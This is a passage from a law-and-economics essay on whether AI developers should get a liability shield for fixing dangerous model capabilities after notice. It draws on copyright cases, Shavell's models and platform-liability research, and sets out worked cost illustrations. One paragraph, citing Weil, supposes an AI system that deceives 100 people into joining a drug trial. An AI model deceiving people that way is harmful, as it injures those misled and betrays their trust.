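The scheme also takes its categories from copyright. A novelist can use provenance records to find out whether a model was trained on her book. The records are less informative about a capability derived from ordinary chemistry, since every document in the training set might have a valid license. Watermarks would do little to stop someone from following a model's instructions for making a weapon. A version of the scheme for weapons and cyberattacks would need to replace several of these conditions with tests of what the model can do.

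### Can a later fix undo an earlier wrong?

The strongest legal case against relying on repairs also comes from copyright. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that neither unlearning nor filtering can remove liability for unlawful training. For the sake of argument, they assume that the repair is perfect. Its outputs have exactly the same probabilities as those of a model retrained without the disputed works:

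$$P^{*}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{retrained}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is any prompt, $y$ any answer and $P^{*}$ the probability that the repaired model gives that answer. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that meeting this standard does not solve the legal problem, though engineers tend to think it does, because the infringement was the copying, which happened when the developer downloaded the works and trained on them. Repairing the model later may reduce the penalty, as returning stolen property may for a thief, but it does not undo the infringement.

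They add that the weights may themselves be an infringing copy. American law counts something as a copy if it is stable and a person can perceive the work from it, with a machine's help if necessary. Weights are stable files, and people have extracted training text from models. A filter that hides a passage from ordinary users doesn't change the weights. The developer may also have broken a license or a website's terms when it collected the data, and changing the model's answers later would not undo that breach.

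Their argument assumes that training on copyrighted works without permission is infringement, which courts have not generally accepted. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case they rely on, the judge held in 2025 that the training was fair use, though he let claims over the company's pirated library continue. If training is lawful, there may be no earlier wrong for a later fix to cure.

The completed-act argument is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. Copying a novel without permission can injure its author at once, even if the model never reproduces a sentence, but a model that could help attack a water plant does not injure the plant's owner until someone uses it for that. If the developer removes access on March 20 and the attack would have come in May, removing access prevents the injury. Careless training might later count as evidence of negligence, but the owner ordinarily has no claim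 for damages without a loss.

For attacks before the repair, the comparison with copyright is closer. Nothing the developer does on March 20 can undo the damage in February, but a takedown shield doesn't require that. The legislature would give up the victim's claim to get quicker repairs, as Congress did in section 512 for infringing files that hosts had already stored. Utsunomiya and colleagues show that a developer can't expect courts to invent such an exception for unlawful training, but they don't show that a legislature is barred from creating one for dangerous capabilities.

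The point about recoverable copies also applies to capabilities that a filter merely hides. The mere presence of a copyrighted work in the file may be unlawful, but the relevant factors for a capability are who can get at the file and how hard recovery would be. A court could therefore reasonably accept a filter on a well-guarded hosted model and reject the same filter for weights on a public website.

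## Whether a liability shield would produce care or neglect

A developer that can escape liability by fixing its model later has less reason to pay for testing, data selection and safeguards before release. This may be harmless if somebody reports the capability early and the fix works, but otherwise the damage could be severe.

### An illustration with invented figures

All amounts in this illustration are in millions of dollars. A developer spends $x$ on care before release, and the chance that the released model has a harmful capability is

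$$p(x) = 0.10\,e^{-x/10}$$

A developer that spends nothing runs a 10 percent chance, and one that spends 10 runs a 3.7 percent chance. If nobody fixes the model, the capability does harm of $H = 1{,}000$. A fix costs $F = 20$, and a share $s$ of the harm happens before it. If the fix works, a harmful capability costs society

$$L = sH + F$$

and the expected total cost, including care, is

$$C(x) = x + p(x)L$$

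*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) uses the same kind of formula for accidents in general. Here, the first million spent on care lowers the expected loss by about $L/100$, so care is worth paying for only if $L$ exceeds 100, which requires $s$ to exceed 0.08. Above that point, the best amount to spend is $10\ln(L/100)$.

Under full liability, the developer pays for all the harm as well as the fix, so its costs match society's and it chooses the best amount of care. Under a shield that covers all harm before the fix, it pays only for care and the fix. The first million spent on care would save it about 0.2 million, so it spends nothing on care, whatever the value of $s$.

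Suppose testers find the capability quickly, so that $s$ is 0.05. $L$ is then 70, which is too little to justify any care, so even a developer under full liability would spend nothing. The expected cost is 7 under either rule. The shield does not make the model more dangerous in this case, but it leaves the victims to bear the harm.

If half the harm comes before the fix, $L$ rises to 520. A developer under full liability spends 16.5 on care, which cuts the chance of a harmful capability to 1.9 percent, and the expected cost is 26.5. The shielded developer still spends nothing, and the expected cost is 52.

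Early reports help much less if the fix is unreliable. Suppose $s$ is 0.05 again, but the fix fails half the time. On average, half of the remaining 950 of harm also occurs, so $L$ is 50 + 20 + 475 = 545. Under a shield that protects developers for attempting a fix, whether or not it works, the developer takes no care and the expected cost is 54.5, compared with about 27 under full liability. A failure rate of one half is not too pessimistic for changes to the weights, given how easily researchers have restored unlearned skills, though filters on hosted models should do better.

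Full liability is a demanding benchmark, since many developers might owe nothing for a criminal's attack. Without liability, the developer would have no financial reason even to pay for the fix, and the expected cost would be 100. A shield alone could not improve on this because, as in *Cox v. Sony*, it offers no benefit to a company that would not be liable anyway.

### What the economics of platforms adds

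*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that connects firms with users. Some of the firms are harmful. The platform can sometimes deter them by charging more, or it can spend money to find and block them.

If harmful firms can pay for all the damage they do, the law doesn't need to hold the platform liable, because those firms will stay away. If they can pay little and the platform owes nothing, the platform lets them in and spends nothing on detection. Criminals who use a model to attack a water plant probably couldn't pay for the damage, so this result counts against a broad liability shield for developers.

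Hua and Spier do not conclude that the platform should always pay for everything the harmful firms cannot. When the firms pay little, the best amount for the platform to owe each time harm occurs is

$$w_p^* = d - w_s - \left(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\theta_b}\right)(\hat{w} - w_s), \qquad \hat{w} = \frac{\alpha_b - \alpha_g}{\theta_b - \theta_g}$$

Here $d$ is the harm and $w_s$ is the damages the firm itself pays. $\theta_b$ and $\theta_g$ are the chances that a dealing with a harmful or a safe firm causes harm, and $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_g$ are each kind of firm's gain from it. Suppose the harm is 100, a harmful firm causes it 50% of the time and a safe firm 10%, their gains are 30 and 20 respectively, and neither pays damages. Then $\hat{w}$ is 25, and the platform should owe 80. If it owed the full 100, it would spend too much on blocking, because it would ignore what the blocked firms lose.

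Such a discount makes sense for careless sellers, but few people would count a terrorist's gain as a benefit. If the attacker's gain doesn't count, the discount disappears and the platform should owe the full 100. A better reason for a discount is that filters also block honest scientists, and the developer may not fully bear their loss.

Hua and Spier find liability unnecessary when customers can see how hard a platform works at safety and consider all the harm in deciding what to buy, because their choices then push the platform to take care. Most victims of a weapons attack are not the developer's customers, so developers don't face the same pressure from the market.

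Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2021), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, study a rule closer to the proposed bargain. Under this rule, which they compare to a negligence rule, an online marketplace escapes liability for products that infringe intellectual property only if it does a minimum amount of screening. Screening protects brand owners from imitators, which encourages them to develop new products. But the marketplace may respond by raising its commission, and if the increase is large enough, brand owners develop fewer products than before. A developer could similarly pass the cost of care on to startups that build on its model. The comparison is loose, since Jeon and colleagues assume that the copies do no direct harm to buyers, but their finding is a reason not to demand more care than the danger justifies.

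Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, conclude that economics "fails to justify a broad shield against liability" given that platforms can profit from bad actors and monitor them automatically. This argument applies well to hosted models, whose developers can run classifiers on every request, but less well to open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor copies on other people's computers.

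### The incentive not to test

A shield can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Suppose the developer could pay 1 million for a test before release that was certain to detect the capability, and could then fix the model for 20 million before anyone was hurt. Testing and any fix would cost 3 million on average, which is 1 million for the test plus a 10 percent chance of paying 20 million. If the developer takes no care and half the harm comes before the fix, the expected cost to society is 52 million.

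A developer under full liability would run the test. The shielded developer pays 3 on average if it tests and only 2 if it waits for a complaint, so it waits, even though waiting costs society 49.

The temptation to skip testing is greater if the shield, like section 512, protects only those who did not already know of the problem. The rule on willful blindness would probably not apply to a company that had never run the test.

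Liability without a shield can discourage testing too. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan points out that a company's records of its own investigations may help it prove that it was careful, but they also help plaintiffs prove that it knew of the danger. Proof that it knew can expose the company to punitive damages, which courts award beyond compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Manufacturers of toxic substances have had the same incentive not to investigate, but Ramakrishnan finds it more troubling in AI because so much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

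He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that cause harm after failing to look for it or failing to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for the same failures. But he doubts such changes would be enough, and thinks the law must require developers to investigate risks and let outsiders check their work. In 2024 he thought detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

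Copyright law can also discourage repairs. Anderson, writing in a New York University law journal, explains that a developer with an ongoing relationship to its users may be more exposed to liability for their infringement than one that releases a model and then has no contact with them. But the developer needs that relationship to send updates. Anderson would instead ask whether the developer could reasonably have chosen a better design or process, and would consider whether it let outsiders study the model. *Cox* has probably reduced the exposure to liability that Anderson describes, but a liability rule for dangerous capabilities could easily create the same problem if it treated the ability to fix a model as grounds for suing the developer.

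### Harms larger than a firm can pay

Full liability produces the right amount of care only if victims sue and the developer can pay. Shavell writes the expected cost to a party that might cause harm as

$$x + p(x)\,q\min\{h, y\}$$

where $q$ is the chance that the party faces a lawsuit after causing harm, $h$ is the harm and $y$ is the party's assets. Any harm beyond $y$ costs the party nothing extra. Both weaknesses affect AI, since the harm could be enormous and investigators might catch an attacker without learning which model he used.

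If the developer in the illustration has assets of only 200, and half the harm occurs before the fix, it spends 6.9 on care instead of 16.5, because it can't lose more than 200. Once the capability has caused 500 of harm, the developer is bankrupt whatever it does, so it has no financial reason to pay for the fix. The remaining 500 of harm follows, and the expected cost is about 57.

With the shield, the developer would pay for the fix to save itself, and the expected cost would be 52. A shield can therefore do better than liability when a developer is close to ruin. But if a regulator could force the fix, the expected cost under liability would be about 33.

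Ramakrishnan gives an example with larger figures, in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic $10 million safety program would cut the chance of that harm from 2 percent to 1 percent, a $50 million program to 0.5 percent, and a $200 million program to 0.1 percent. The $200 million program is best for society because it reduces the expected harm to $200 million, compared with $2 billion under the basic program.

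The developer weighs the programs differently because it can lose no more than $5 billion. If it must pay whenever harm occurs, its expected costs, including the program, are $60 million for the basic program, $75 million for the $50 million program and $205 million for the $200 million program, so it chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would do better because extra care would improve the developer's chances in court.

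That argument works only up to a point. If the $50 million program guaranteed a win, the developer would choose it over an expected cost of $60 million. But even complete immunity would not persuade a purely self-interested company to spend $200 million to avoid losing $60 million. A safe harbor with demanding conditions has the same limit, so the best program would have to be compulsory.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between liability and safety rules on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know their models better than regulators do, which favors liability. The possible size of the harm and the difficulty of tracing it favor rules that apply before release.

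Gabriel Weil, who criticized the shield in Illinois's SB 3444, thinks courts could deal with enormous harms by imposing punitive damages after near misses, while the developer can still pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives the example of an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims could recover an additional $20 million.

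Weil acknowledges that juries would find such risks hard to estimate, and that current law usually allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The method also works poorly if smaller incidents rarely precede catastrophic ones. A reply in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* concedes that companies might eliminate the smaller incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk.

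A takedown shield would undermine Weil's method by barring claims for the small early harms that give courts a chance to impose these damages. An early attack on one water plant might be the best evidence that a model could help attack a hundred, but the shield would stop the plant's owner from bringing that evidence to court.

### Reputation

Developers also have reasons other than damages to be careful. If the shielded developer would lose 200 in business when the public discovered the capability, it would spend 7.9 on care. With half the harm coming before the fix, the expected cost to society would fall from 52 to 31.5, not far above the 26.5 under full liability. But this incentive depends on the public learning of the problem, and notices about the most dangerous capabilities would be partly secret.

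Lawsuits often bring publicity, and Ramakrishnan cites a summary of research which found that the risk of reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the damages do. The complaint in one case over a teenager's suicide alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly. A shield that ended comparable cases over dangerous capabilities early would prevent courts from examining such claims.

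### The case for a shield

The best argument for a shield is that it would produce earlier notices, because a developer that gains protection by responding to notices has more reason to welcome them. The illustration so far leaves out this effect, since it holds $s$ constant across rules.

Suppose $s$ is 0.5 under full liability but 0.2 under the shield. The shielded developer still takes no care, but $L$ falls to 220 and the expected cost to 22, compared with 26.5 under full liability. The shield is better if it brings $s$ below about 0.245.

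Nobody knows whether a shield would have such a large effect. A developer liable for all harm, regardless of what it knew, would already want early reports, because the harm would keep growing until it fixed the problem. A developer would have reason to avoid reports mainly if it expected ignorance to help it in court. The argument for a shield is therefore stronger where liability depends on knowledge than where it is strict.

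Supporters also say a shield would give small developers certainty. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* argues that lawsuits drain startups' time and money and that large companies can survive them more easily. The firm invests in AI startups, so it has an interest in the outcome. It wants lawmakers to consider capping damages, and it wants courts to dismiss weak claims quickly. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) adds that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make liability consistent and fair.

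Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only activities whose risks exceed their expected benefits. If an AI project also benefits people who don't pay for it, he would have the government subsidize the project rather than excuse its harm. Ramakrishnan thinks such benefits are a reason to prefer negligence. An open-weight model might help a few attackers and many more defenders, and under strict liability the developer would be liable for the harm without any credit for the benefit. Weil's solution is sound in principle, but it would be hard to design a subsidy that paid the developer for every attack its model helped someone prevent.

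Small developers have a weaker case for protection from claims over dangerous capabilities than from AI lawsuits in general. A startup has little need for this shield unless its model can do great harm, and in that case it probably couldn't pay for the damage. In Shavell's analysis, safety rules work better than liability for this kind of party.

A narrower rule could keep much of the benefit. One of a16z's own proposals would protect developers from liability for the report itself when they promptly tell a federal agency about a failure. The law could, for example, bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them sue over the harm. Developers would then have less to fear from investigating problems, but would still have to pay for harm they could have prevented.

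### The case against a shield

Opponents of a shield think the law should make developers act before anyone is hurt. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. Injured people could sue individually or as a group within six years of discovering the injury, and developers could not force them into arbitration. The institute says the bill would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

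The illustration supports this view when much of the harm comes early. In the extreme case, one attack does all the damage before anyone sends a notice, so $s$ is 1. The shielded developer spends nothing on care, then spends 20 on a useless fix to qualify for protection, and the expected cost is 102. Under full liability, the developer would spend 23 on care and the expected cost would be 33.

Care can also mean deciding not to release a model. Weil argues that negligence law cannot hold a developer liable for releasing a model when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania court's statement that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. If a shield covered all harm before the first notice, the developer could avoid a ruling on whether the release was negligent, even if it had been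 reckless.

A supporter of the shield can fairly reply that legislators may not be willing to pass full liability. If developers now expect to owe nothing, the expected cost in the illustration is 100. A law that created both liability and a shield would reduce it to 52 in the case where half the harm comes early. Legislators who would reject liability alone might accept this compromise, which resembles the one Congress made in 1998. But this argument justifies a shield only if it comes with new liability, which SB 3444 did not include.

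### Three possible amendments

A legislature could require a minimum level of care, exclude catastrophic harm from the shield, or protect only developers whose fixes pass an outside test. The table shows the illustration's expected costs for the rules that need no further assumptions about catastrophes. A developer that does not qualify for a shield faces full liability.

| Rule | $s$ = 0.05, fix works | $s$ = 0.5, fix works | $s$ = 0.05, fix fails half the time |
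|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Full liability | 7 | 26.5 | 27 |
| Plain shield | 7 | 52 | 54.5 |
| Shield only with at least 16.5 spent on care | 7 | 26.5 | 27 |
| Shield only for fixes that work | 7 | 52 | 27 |

Suppose the shield requires a minimum level of care. When half the harm comes early, a developer that accepts this condition pays 16.5 for care and an expected 0.4 for the fix. It would expect to pay 26.5 without the shield, so it accepts. When reports come early and fixes work, it would rather decline the shield and face an expected cost of 7, which avoids spending money on unnecessary care.

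A regulator may not know the right minimum level of care for each developer. Suppose half of all developers have models that could do 400 of harm, the rest have models that could do 1,600, and half the harm comes before the fix. The best amount to spend on care is 7.9 for the first group and 21 for the second. If each developer spends its best amount, the average expected cost is 24.5. If every developer spends 16.5 instead, the average is 26.5. Under a plain shield it is 52, so an imperfect minimum would be much better than none.

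Shavell would normally keep liability alongside a minimum care requirement, so that the most dangerous parties have a reason to exceed the minimum. In his numerical example, parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best requirement without liability was $86.12 of care. If parties also faced liability, with $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the requirement could fall to $70 because most would choose to spend more. With $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued, liability was too weak to add anything.

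An article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional suggested that companies that met best practices set by the industry or a standards body would effectively have a safe harbor. That would give developers certainty, but little reason to invent better precautions.

The condition also fails if developers expect little liability. If the developer in the second column expects to pay only 10 percent of the harm, its expected cost is 7 without the shield and 16.9 with it, so it declines the shield. A legislature could make the minimum compulsory, but the penalty would have to be large enough to deter violations. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's 2025 law on advanced AI caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A company that could save 16.5 million by skipping care might well risk such a fine.

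A safe harbor could exclude catastrophic harm, the reverse of SB 3444, which shielded developers only from the largest harms. Suppose the 500 of expected early harm consists of 100 of ordinary harm and a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe costing 10,000. A developer that remained liable for the catastrophe would spend 14.4 on care, and the expected cost would be 26.7, almost as low as under full liability.

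That result assumes the developer could pay 10,000. If it had only 1,000, it would expect to pay 40 for the catastrophe. Adding 20 for the fix gives 60, which is below the 100 needed to make care worthwhile, so it would spend nothing on care. The expected cost would return to 52 even if somebody still paid for the fix.

Compulsory insurance could address this. Weil proposes requiring coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so the developer would have to satisfy an insurer before releasing the model. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance without liability would not make companies bear the costs of their risks. A shield that covered catastrophes would therefore make an insurance requirement largely pointless.

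Weil also opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of nuclear power producers and required them to insure up to the limit. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI. His objection applies to any cap on catastrophic claims, including one offered in exchange for a good repair. To preserve his near-miss damages, a law would also have to exclude from the shield small harms that revealed a catastrophic risk.

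If an outside body tests the fix, a developer whose fix fails loses protection and owes damages for the harm both before and after the fix. When fixes fail half the time, the developer therefore spends 16.5 on care, and the expected cost is about 27. The test does not have to be perfect, because even if the testing body wrongly approved one in five bad fixes, the developer would spend 14.4 and the expected cost would be 27.3.

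Testing whether a repair ended the danger does not address harm that happened before the repair, so the test cannot replace a minimum level of care. It would also make the shield less certain, since a developer could spend heavily on a repair and still fail. For a hosted model, the law could reduce that uncertainty by letting the developer keep its protection if it withdrew the model until a repair passed. For an open-weight model, the developer would almost always lose the shield if the test were applied honestly, because old copies would still be in use.
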